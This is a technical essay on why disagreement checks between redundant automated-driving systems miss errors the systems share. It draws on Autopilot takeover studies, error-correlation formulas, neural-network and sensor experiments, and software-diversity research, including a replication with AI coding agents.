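Drivers give many reasons for taking over. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of Tesla's later Full Self-Driving Beta. In the transcripts, she counted 18 mentions of erratic steering, 11 of steering into adjacent traffic, 25 of harsh braking, 17 of enjoying driving by hand and 14 of practical matters such as a trip being too short. She also counted 19 mentions of the system switching itself off because the driver was not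 paying attention. These counts come from searches for nearby keywords, so they show the variety of reasons better than their frequency on the road. In a survey reported in *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% of respondents said they disengage the automation when they do not trust it, and 68% when driving is fun.

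Some of these takeovers make the check look worse than it is. If Autopilot brakes for no reason and the driver takes over, both systems may be steering straight ahead, so the check raises no alarm and the evaluation records a missed disengagement. Other takeovers make the check look better than it is, such as when a driver turns the wheel to leave the motorway. The driver's steering angle can then differ greatly from the network's, and the evaluation records a correct alarm although Autopilot did nothing wrong.

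*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) screened 5,781 takeovers for signs of danger, using seven indicators, and reviewed 749 cases by hand. Only 85 of the 5,781 involved braking harder than 5 m/s² within three seconds. Time to collision fell below two seconds in 142 of the 3,662 takeovers that had a usable measure of it. Most takeovers therefore look calm, but that does not show they were unnecessary, because a driver who reacts early to a wrong decision by the system may never have to brake hard.

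A more direct test is to find out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that sends the scene at the moment of takeover to a traffic simulation, where the automated system continues to drive. If the system handles the situation, the platform classifies the takeover as a false positive. The result depends on how accurate the simulation is, and because the method starts from takeovers, it cannot find errors that did not lead to one.

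### A network that learned from Autopilot

In the driving experiment, the secondary system depended on the primary, although Fridman and colleagues describe it as "independently trained" in their 2019 abstract. Its training target was the steering angle recorded while Autopilot was driving, so it learned to predict what Autopilot would do. The researchers present this as an advantage because Autopilot labels the data automatically. The recordings mostly show a car keeping to its lane, so the network could learn a good deal about lane keeping from them, but it could also learn Autopilot's mistakes.

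How much this matters depends on how regular a mistake is. Suppose that at a certain kind of lane split the car should go straight, but Autopilot sometimes steers 4 degrees to one side, and nothing in the video indicates whether it will. The network is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns roughly the average of Autopilot's angles for such scenes.

| How often Autopilot makes the mistake | Angle the network learns | Difference during the mistake | One-second total | Alarm? |
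|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.4° | 3.6° | 10.8 | Yes |
| 5 times in 10 | 2° | 2° | 6 | No |
| Every time | 4° | 0° | 0 | No |

The check catches a mistake only if Autopilot makes it occasionally. With these numbers, the alarms stop once Autopilot makes the mistake in more than one scene in six. This is a weakness in a safety check, since a driver is more likely to encounter a frequent mistake than a rare one. More data of the same kind would not help, because the network would only learn the mistake more precisely.

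Real training is less tidy than this example. Recordings under Autopilot control stop when the driver takes over, so they contain less of Autopilot's worst steering, and the network may fail to copy a habit that appears in few of its 100,000 frames. Still, the example suggests that a disagreement in this experiment meant either that the steering was unusual for Autopilot in that kind of scene or that the network could not handle the scene. Either may accompany danger, which would explain how the check predicted disengagements fairly well even if the network had not learned the correct steering.

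### Related work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers do not appear to have published a replication in 2025 or 2026 that ran two complete driving systems on the same road scenes and counted how often both were wrong. Companies may have done this privately, and an obscure study could exist. The Connected Dependability Cage has run in a full-sized car, but it compares lists of detected objects, not driving decisions.

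*TakeAD* (2025) uses a similar steering comparison to improve a driving model. While the model drives, a second driving program, called the expert, runs in the background. If their steering differs by more than 0.2, the expert takes control for two seconds, and the researchers use the recording to improve the model. The method treats the expert as the standard for correct driving. As in the Autopilot experiment, the steering comparison would not detect an error that both systems share, so it would not trigger a takeover.

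*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) comes closer to providing the missing evidence, though it does not involve a disagreement check. Its researchers tested eight autopilots and found one type of failure in all of them, in at least two types of scenario for each. This is reason to doubt that separately built systems fail in unrelated ways. But two autopilots can have the same type of failure and still fail in different tests, and a disagreement check would then catch many of the errors. Estimating how many it would miss requires both systems' results on each test, including what each did when both were wrong.

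## How error correlation sets the miss rate

The check raises no alarm when the secondary makes the same error as the primary. The share of the primary's errors missed this way depends on how often each system is wrong, how strongly their errors are correlated (ρ), and how often two wrong outputs match (*q*). The error correlation, ρ, is zero if the systems fail independently. The match rate, *q*, is the share of joint failures in which the two wrong outputs agree within the tolerance. The formula below covers only these shared errors. The check also misses errors smaller than the tolerance and errors in outputs it does not compare.

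### From error rates to missed errors

Let *p*₁ be the probability that the primary is wrong in a randomly chosen scene, and *p*₂ the same for the secondary. Independent systems would both be wrong with probability *p*₁*p*₂. To get ρ, take the actual probability of a joint failure, subtract *p*₁*p*₂, and divide by the standard deviations of the two errors, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives the probability of a joint failure:

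P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If both systems have the same error rate *p*, the square root is simply *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the whole expression by *p* gives the chance that the secondary is wrong when the primary is wrong:

P(secondary wrong, given primary wrong) = *p* + ρ(1 − *p*)

Only a share *q* of these joint failures match, so the check misses a fraction *q*(*p* + ρ(1 − *p*)) of the primary's errors. When errors are rare and ρ is much larger than *p*, this fraction is about ρ*q*.

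For a yes-or-no decision such as braking, two systems that are both wrong always make the same decision, so *q* is 1. Suppose each system makes the wrong braking decision in 1 scene out of 10,000. In 100 million scenes, the primary system is wrong 10,000 times.

| ρ | Joint failure rate | Joint failures in 100 million scenes | Share of the primary's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.01% |
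| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 100 | 1% |
| 0.6 | about 6 in 100,000 | about 6,000 | 60% |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in many fields, multiplies the joint failures here by a hundred. This happens because *p*² is so small that the ρ term exceeds it once ρ is greater than *p*. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the systems. Making both ten times more reliable cuts joint failures a hundredfold if their errors are independent, but only tenfold if ρ stays at 0.6.

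The ImageNet counts can be used to check the arithmetic. ResNet was wrong on 25.2% of the images, VGG on 29.0%, and both on 20.2%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 7.3%. Dividing the excess of 12.9 points by the square root (0.197) gives a ρ of about 0.65. The networks gave the same wrong answer on about 53% of the images they both got wrong, so *q* is 0.53. Because the two error rates differ, the calculation uses the first formula divided by *p*₁, which shows that VGG was wrong on 80% of ResNet's errors. Multiplying by *q* gives a miss rate of 42.5%, which matches, within rounding, the 42.4% calculated from the recall that Fridman and colleagues published.

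The match is expected because ρ and *q* come from the same counts. The formula is more useful for estimating what the miss rate would have been under other conditions. With independent errors and the same *q*, the check would have missed about 15% of ResNet's errors. The shortcut ρ*q* gives 35%, which is too low because it assumes errors are rare, and these networks are wrong far too often for that.

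The shortcut can fail much more badly when one system is worse than the other. Suppose the primary is wrong in 1 scene out of 10,000, the secondary is wrong in 1 out of 100, and the secondary is wrong every time the primary is. A check on braking would miss all of the primary's errors, yet ρ would be only about 0.1. With these error rates, ρ cannot be higher, because 99% of the secondary's errors occur when the primary is right. A low ρ therefore indicates a low miss rate only if the two error rates are similar.

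It is safer to ask directly how often the secondary is wrong when the primary is wrong. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) uses a dependency factor of this kind, multiplying one version's error rate by the factor to get the rate at which two versions fail together. Comparing publications requires checking which of the two numbers each one reports.

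### What happens when engineers assume independence

Weast (2020), in the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, proposes two sensing channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to support safe driving alone. Weast supposes that each channel has a safety-relevant failure once in 10,000 hours and multiplies the two rates to get one joint failure in 100 million hours, ten times the target of 10 million hours.

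That multiplication assumes ρ is zero. Treating each hour as one trial, the formula gives a joint failure about every 990,000 hours at a ρ of 0.01, and about every 17,000 hours at 0.6. Weast puts human drivers at one injury accident in about 50,000 hours, so if every joint failure caused a crash, the pair with a ρ of 0.6 would be worse than a human. Meeting the target of 10 million hours would require a ρ below about 0.0009. Different sensors are a good reason to expect a lower correlation, but not to assume one that low without evidence.

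When errors are positively correlated, assuming they are independent always makes redundancy look better than it is. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives this result for systems built from several AI agents and reports correlations between 0.58 and 0.92 for such agents. When a task needs every part to work, the same assumption makes the system look less reliable than it is, because failures that coincide spoil fewer tasks.

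*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reviews experiments with conventional software and concludes that running two different programs lowers the failure probability by one or two orders of magnitude on average. If both systems err rarely and equally often, a tenfold improvement corresponds to an error correlation ρ of about 0.1, and a hundredfold improvement to about 0.01. With a ρ of 0.6, the improvement is less than twofold.

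Adding a third system and taking a majority vote may not help. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier formula for the error rate of a vote among three equally good versions, 3α*p*(1 − α) + α²*p*, where *p* is each version's error rate and α is the dependency factor. If α is 0.6, the vote is wrong 1.08 times as often as a single version. This result depends on the formula's assumption about how often all three fail together. As *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote.

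Wen and colleagues found that a two-version system could be more reliable than a three-version one, partly because it can withhold a decision when its two versions differ. However, a car approaching a stopped vehicle cannot withhold its decision for long.

### How often wrong answers match

For two systems with graded outputs, ρ alone does not determine the miss rate. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps* notes that the value of diversity also depends on whether simultaneous failures are identical. If the car needs to brake at 4 m/s² but one system holds speed and the other brakes at 2 m/s², a tolerance of 1 m/s² produces an alarm and a tolerance of 3 m/s² does not. Loosening the tolerance therefore raises *q* and leaves ρ unchanged, provided that what counts as a wrong decision stays the same.

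There appear to be no published measurements of *q* for driving decisions. Language models are a distant substitute, and their match rates can be well above the averages of 42% and 60% given earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

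Individual pairs can be even more extreme. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A designer who has not measured *q* should therefore not assume it is small just because the output has many possible values. A planner could choose any speed in response to a stopped vehicle, but two planners that are both wrong could easily make the same mistake of carrying on as before.

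### Correlations on small image tasks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) made an early attempt to measure ρ with automated driving in mind. They trained pairs of small neural networks on images from two public collections. The EMNIST images were 28 pixels square and showed handwritten letters in 26 classes. The CIFAR10 images were small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes.

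The two networks in a pair could have the same or different training data, architectures and methods for setting their starting weights, which gave eight combinations. To make the architectures differ, the researchers added a third convolutional layer to one network. They ran each combination ten times, and four of the combinations are enough to show the pattern.

| What the two networks shared | EMNIST: ρ | EMNIST: average accuracy | CIFAR10: ρ | CIFAR10: average accuracy |
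|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Data only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Architecture and starting method | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| None of these | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Adding one layer to the architecture had almost no effect on the error correlation. Training on separate data lowered the correlation noticeably, but even the most different pairs made errors that were far from independent. One extra layer is a modest change, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that work in fundamentally different ways.

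The lower correlation came with lower accuracy, and the two effects roughly cancelled on EMNIST. If both networks in a pair had the average accuracy, then by the formula they would both be wrong on about 6.5% of the images in the first row and in the last. On CIFAR10, joint failures rose from about 22% to 26%. Separate data therefore helped the check catch a larger share of errors without reducing the number of joint failures. The drop in accuracy is puzzling, because Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on half of the data to keep the comparison fair.

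They also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, depending on the pair of networks and the image collection. In the most certain group, it was 0.99 or 1.0. Errors were presumably rare in that group, so this figure may rest on few images, but when one network made an error there, the other almost always did too.

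Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to reduce the correlation by adding a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Whenever one network misclassified a training image, the penalty discouraged the other from assigning probability to the same wrong class. On EMNIST, a moderate penalty lowered ρ from about 0.7 to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

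Stronger penalties pushed ρ below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. If two networks are each wrong on 28% of the images and ρ is 0.3, both are wrong on about 14%, more than twice as many as before. The correlation fell largely because each network made many new errors of its own, which does not improve safety. The penalty acts on matching wrong answers, so it may also have lowered *q*, but the published results do not include *q*. A different penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made ρ negative but improved combined performance less.

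At least one of five ordinarily trained networks was right on 96% of the EMNIST images, so all five were wrong on about 4%. Five networks with independent errors and the 7.55% error rate the researchers used for comparison would all be wrong on about 2.5 images in a million.

Giving the networks different inputs reduced error correlation more than training them differently. In the last experiment, five networks learned to recognise three-dimensional handwritten digits from the 3D-MNIST collection, each from flat images taken at a different angle. The average error correlation was 0.24 without any penalty. At the networks' average accuracy of about 75%, a second network would be wrong on about 43% of a first network's errors, compared with about 74% for the most similar EMNIST pairs. A strong penalty lowered the correlation to 0.15, but left two of the five networks with accuracies of 20%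 or less.

The experiments used toy tasks, not road data, and Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary. Recognising a digit from two angles also differs from observing a road with a camera and a lidar, because the two sensors respond to different physical properties. The experiments are good evidence that separate training does not guarantee independent errors, but they do not provide a value of ρ for a car.

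### Two detectors on real roads

No count of joint failures has been published for two complete driving systems, so the closest recent evidence on ρ from real roads comes from object detection. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. They do not calculate a correlation, but they report all the percentages needed to calculate it with the formula.

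| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | ρ | Share of the camera's misses that the lidar also misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 0.16 | 28% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 0.29 | 46% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 0.36 | 57% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 0.51 | 76% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 0.40 | 58% |

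When both detectors miss an object, their lists agree about it, so *q* is 1 for missed objects. The check would fail to flag 58% of the objects the camera missed if the camera detector were the primary, and 78% of the objects the lidar missed if the lidar detector were the primary, although ρ is the same in both cases. The lidar finds more objects overall, so the camera is less useful as a check on the lidar than the lidar is as a check on the camera.

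The correlation is clearly lower than for the EMNIST and CIFAR10 pairs, which supports using different sensors. It is lowest close to the car, where there is least time to react. But the two detectors' misses overlap more as distance increases, and a car at 72 km/h needs to detect a stopped vehicle from much further away than 10 metres.

The high miss rates do not measure how often a car would fail to brake, because the labelled objects include distant and partly hidden ones that may not matter to the car's next decision. Weast argues that a sensor that misses an object in one frame out of 60 has not necessarily failed in a way that affects safety. Cao and colleagues counted only missed objects, not false detections or wrong positions. When they substituted other detectors, the proportions changed, but several of the patterns persisted.

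The value of 0.40 was measured for one pair of detectors and one kind of error, but it rules out the idea that a camera and a lidar fail independently just because they work differently. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao, 2026) proposes a related measure of error coverage, tested in a driving simulator, that is relevant to choosing a second system.

### Why redundancy saves little testing

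The size of ρ also determines how much testing a redundant system needs. If a system passes all *N* test scenes, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*, because a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100 million scenes therefore takes about 300 million scenes without a failure.

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing required. Suppose the pair counts as failed only when both systems are wrong. If their errors are independent, each system can fail once in 10,000 scenes and the pair will still meet the target. Testing a system to that failure rate takes only 30,000 scenes without an error. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations.

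| Design | Error rate each system may have | Clean test scenes needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Two systems, ρ = 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Two systems, ρ = 0.0001 | 1 in 16,000 | about 50,000 |
| Two systems, ρ = 0.01 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Two systems, ρ = 0.6 | 1 in 60 million | 180 million |

Redundancy greatly reduces the number of test scenes needed only when the error correlation ρ is about as small as the systems' error rate. At a ρ of 0.6, it reduces the number by less than half. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that separate test data for each system and the stricter confidence needed for two tests multiply the total by about 2.5, so there may be no reduction at all.

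They apply this argument to fatal accidents in Germany, where at least 250 million kilometres were driven per death in 2019. After adding margins for statistical confidence and for higher safety than human drivers, they estimate that directly testing one perception system would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of the country's economic output that year. Two systems with independent errors would require only 52 million images, or about €40 million at the same price per image. With an error correlation ρ of 0.01, the requirement rises to 36.9 billion images and the cost to about €29 billion. They call some of the inputs ad hoc assumptions, so the orders of magnitude matter more than the exact figures.

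Showing that ρ is small enough to justify the smaller test takes nearly as much data as the direct test. Even if the true correlation is zero, an estimate from *N* scenes has a typical error of about 1/√*N*. Showing with 95% confidence that ρ is no larger than 0.0001 requires this error to be well below 0.0001, which takes about 270 million scenes, compared with 300 million for the direct test.

Counting the joint failures leads to the same conclusion. In 270 million scenes, two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 would fail together about three times. With a ρ of 0.0001, they would fail together about five times. These counts are hard to tell apart, so even 270 million scenes may be too few. Any test that could separate the two cases must be long enough to contain several joint failures, but the smaller test was supposed to make observing them unnecessary.

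Detecting a high correlation takes much less data. With a million labelled scenes, an engineer could expect about 100 errors by the primary and check the secondary's output in each. If ρ is 0.6, the secondary would be wrong in about 60 of them, making the correlation obvious. If it were wrong in none, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it shares fewer than about 3% of the primary's errors. The pair would then fail at least 33 times less often than the primary alone, which is valuable but far short of the factor of 10,000 that independence would give.

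Beyond that point, a safety case has to rely on assumptions about why the systems fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) allows engineers to assume independence if technical measures such as different sensors and separate training data support it. The results on EMNIST and nuScenes suggest caution about both measures. If engineers can identify a common cause, the framework recommends splitting the data by that cause and estimating each system's failure rate in each part, for example in rain and in dry weather. Engineers can also use standard models of dependent failure, but must then estimate the strength of the dependence from the same few failures.

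## Why two driving systems make the same mistake

Two driving systems can fail together because they share a camera, a map, a set of training images or some other part. They can also fail together when they have no parts in common but drive on the same road. Removing shared parts does not help in that case, so separate development alone is a weak reason to expect the secondary system to be right when the primary is wrong.

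### Scenes that are hard for any system

Suppose a grey trailer is stopped in fog 50 metres ahead. Many detectors will miss it, even if their designs differ. Any system that misses it will plan for an empty lane and hold its speed, because that is the normal response when nothing appears to be in the way. Two systems can therefore make the same mistake even if they work differently internally.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate development does not make such failures independent. Their model imagines a large population of programs that different teams might write for the same task. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of these programs that fail on it, which is also the chance that a randomly developed program fails on it. Two teams that work without any contact amount to two independent draws from the population,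 so both of their programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the probability of a joint failure:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two systems failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence, and they are more common unless every input is equally hard.

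For example, let θ be 0.001 in 99% of scenes and 0.5 in the other 1%. The average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. If the systems failed independently at that rate, both would fail in about 1 scene in 28,000. But the average of θ² is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, so both fail in 1 scene in 400. That is about 70 times as often, and the error correlation ρ is about 0.41, although nothing in the example connects the two teams.

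*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that the two programs fail independently on any particular input. Their failures are dependent only when the input is unknown. If the primary fails, the scene is probably a hard one, which raises the chance that the secondary fails from 0.6% to about 42%.

Nearly all the joint failures in the example come from the hard 1% of scenes. Removing every error from the easy scenes would lower each system's failure rate by about 17% but hardly change the rate of joint failures. Halving θ in the hard scenes would cut joint failures by three quarters. Long test drives on ordinary roads can therefore improve both systems while barely reducing the errors that a comparison between them misses.

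Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, the share of programs that fail on a given input, so they made up several distributions to illustrate the effect. In one, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, at most 10% of programs fail on any of the rest, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 under this distribution. In a more extreme distribution, which they called perhaps highly unlikely, 60% of programs fail on the hardest inputs, and adding programs makes the vote worse.

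The model has two limits that matter for a disagreement check. It predicts joint failures, but not whether the wrong outputs match. It also describes the average over all the pairs that teams might have built, and a particular pair can do much better. Eckhardt and Lee mention two programs that fail on entirely different inputs.

### When the two systems find different scenes hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two different development methods, A and B, each with its own θ:

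probability of a joint failure = (average of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The covariance is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller concluded that two methods can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

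For example, suppose as before that each method fails half the time in its own hardest 1% of scenes and one time in a thousand in the others. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard scenes changes.

| Share of A's hard scenes that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 400 | 70 times as many |
| Half | 1 in 800 | 35 times as many |
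| 1% (what chance would give) | 1 in 28,000 | The same |
| None | 1 in 91,000 | About a third as many |

Halving the overlap only halves the joint failures. The two methods come close to independence only if they share almost no hard scenes. The first row shows the original model. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later extension of both models, describes it as the worst possible case.

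Engineers have measured negative dependence in real programs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. Researchers later switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs and counted how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. In the strongly negative cases, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always produced a wrong 0, so the two faults could not cause failures on the same input.

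The same would hold for braking. If one system's only mistake is to brake unnecessarily and the other's only mistake is to hold speed when it should brake, they can never both be wrong in the same scene. Two systems that both tend to miss vehicles can both be wrong in the same scene.

### The same mistakes in separately written programs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results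 with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the mistakes behind these figures are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found failures common to programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. About half of the faults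 they found involved two or more programs.

Critics objected, among other things, that the programmers were students rather than professional developers. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment. The result fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, which does not depend on who writes the programs.

In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs by themselves. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. They accepted the 48 programs that passed 200 tests and ran them on a million more. Two or more programs failed on 429 tests, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

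Most of the faulty programs contained a geometry error. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle of radius 5 is enough. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

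Changing the programming language made little difference. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 tests. There were only 429 such tests overall, so at least 399 of them must have caused two or more programs to fail in all three languages.

Both experiments count a failure if any of a program's 241 output values is wrong, so they measure how often programs fail together rather than how often they make the same error. Programs with the same geometry mistake probably give the same wrong values in most cases, but the published totals do not include how often this happened.

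Redundancy still reduced failures on average. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and about 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Littlewood and colleagues report that, on the 1986 programs, voting among three versions was about ten times more reliable on average than using a single version, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

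One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, greatly raised the average for the coding agents. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Voting is very good at removing a mistake that only one program makes, but it did much less to remove the shared geometry mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

Unlike a driving system, a program that makes decisions from radar points has a short written specification and exact right answers. The experiments therefore don't show how often two driving systems would fail together, but they undermine the assumption that developers who never communicate will make unrelated mistakes.

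### Shared sensors, calibration and clocks

Two systems that use the same camera receive the same bad image. If mud covers the part of the lens through which a stopped vehicle would be visible, neither system can detect the vehicle, and both maintain speed. Developing the systems separately can't prevent this error because it arises before either system's software receives the data.

A calibration error is harder to notice because the image looks normal. A system can estimate the distance to a vehicle on a flat road from how far below the horizon its wheels appear. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a vehicle 50 metres away touches the ground about 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the stored camera angle is wrong by half a degree, the system may measure this as 1.2 degrees and place the vehicle 70 metres away. Two systems that use the same calibration would then both plan to brake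 at about 2.8 m/s² when the car needs 4 m/s², and the check would detect no disagreement. The distance error shrinks as the car gets closer, so both systems would later brake harder, but by then the car would need more than 4 m/s².

A shared clock can cause a similar error. If the camera images are 0.2 seconds older than their time stamps indicate, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 4 metres closer to the stopped vehicle than both systems calculate.

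Separate sensors with separate calibration remove many of these faults, but some conditions affect several kinds of sensor at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin. Hardware faults are damage or wear in the sensor. Environmental faults come from outside it, for example from weather. Calibration faults are errors in the stored geometry or light response, and software faults arise in the sensor's own programs before any driving software uses the data. Synergistic faults result from several of these causes acting together. The table lists some conditions from the taxonomy that affect all three kinds of sensor.

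| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain or snow | Loses contrast | Has a shorter range and detects fewer points | Mostly resilient |
| Water, dirt or ice on the sensor | Raindrops or condensation block the view | Dirt or ice blocks the laser light | A layer on the cover weakens the signal |
| Heat | Focus mechanism can fail | Calibration drifts | Calibration drifts |
| Signals from other sensors | Lidar lasers can permanently damage pixels | Other lidars cause false or missing echoes | Other radars interfere |

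A condition that affects two sensors does not always cause a shared error. If fog hides a stopped vehicle from both the camera and the lidar, both systems miss it and their outputs match, so the check raises no alarm. Reflections from a metal barrier may make the radar detect an object that isn't there, but the camera detects nothing, so the check raises an alarm. Conditions that hide objects are therefore more likely to escape a disagreement check than conditions that cause false detections.

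Possenti and colleagues also published software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded sensor data, at four levels of severity. Engineers could use it to test whether two systems fail together under the same fault. The taxonomy describes which faults can occur but does not estimate how often they affect two sensors at the same time on real roads.

Even unrelated software faults can make two systems fail at the same time if the same sensor problem triggers both. In a NASA experiment that Bishop reviews, separately written programs had to detect which motion sensors had failed and ignore them. Two quite different faults in this code often caused failures at the same time, because both took effect when a sensor's status changed. A car's two systems may also be prone to fail together when a camera stops working, even if engineers find no fault common to both.

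### Shared maps

Many driving systems use a stored map of lanes, speed limits and traffic lights. If roadworks have closed a lane that the map still shows as open, two systems that rely on the map may both plan to drive into it. If the map gives a limit of 80 km/h where the limit is now 50, both may choose 80. Their outputs match because both come from the same map entry.

Two systems developed separately will still share map errors if both teams buy the map from the same supplier. Separate maps help only if their makers collected the data separately and recently, since two maps based on the same old survey will both show a lane as open after it has closed. A map error also affects every car that passes the spot until someone corrects it, unlike a brief reflection or a burst of rain.

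The systems can still disagree if one of them gives its cameras priority over the map. That system would detect the cones in the closed lane and plan to go round them. Whether the two systems make the same mistake therefore depends on how much each relies on the map, as well as on whether they share one.

### Shared training data and labels

A driving network learns from recordings that people or other programs have labelled. Suppose the labelling instructions do not mention overturned lorries, so labellers treat them as part of the background. Two networks trained on these labels will both learn not to brake for an overturned lorry. As with ImageNet, testing on images labelled under the same instructions would not reveal the mistake.

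Random labelling mistakes do less harm than mistakes that follow a rule. If labellers miss one lorry in twenty at random, the network can still learn to recognise lorries from the other nineteen. If they follow a rule such as "ignore anything lying on its side", the network gets no contrary examples. The secondary network in the Autopilot experiment is an extreme case of labels passing on a regular mistake, because its labels were Autopilot's own steering.

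Gaps in the training data can cause shared errors, as consistent labelling mistakes do. If neither network's training data includes a horse-drawn carriage, both may fail to recognise one, although they could also misclassify it in different ways and so disagree.

Separate development avoids shared training data only if the teams also collect and label their data separately. Teams with different networks and code may still train on the same public recordings, or send their images to the same labelling company with similar instructions. Even separate data will have some of the same gaps, because events such as overturned lorries are rare on every road. That may be one reason why training on separate images lowered the error correlation only to 0.58 in the experiments on handwritten letters.

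### A rule that both developers misread

Engineers also have to turn traffic law into instructions that a car can follow. Suppose a law requires oncoming traffic to stop for a school bus unless the road is "divided", but does not say whether a painted strip divides a road. If two developers decide that it does and a court would disagree, both cars drive past the bus even though their sensors work and both systems follow their instructions correctly.

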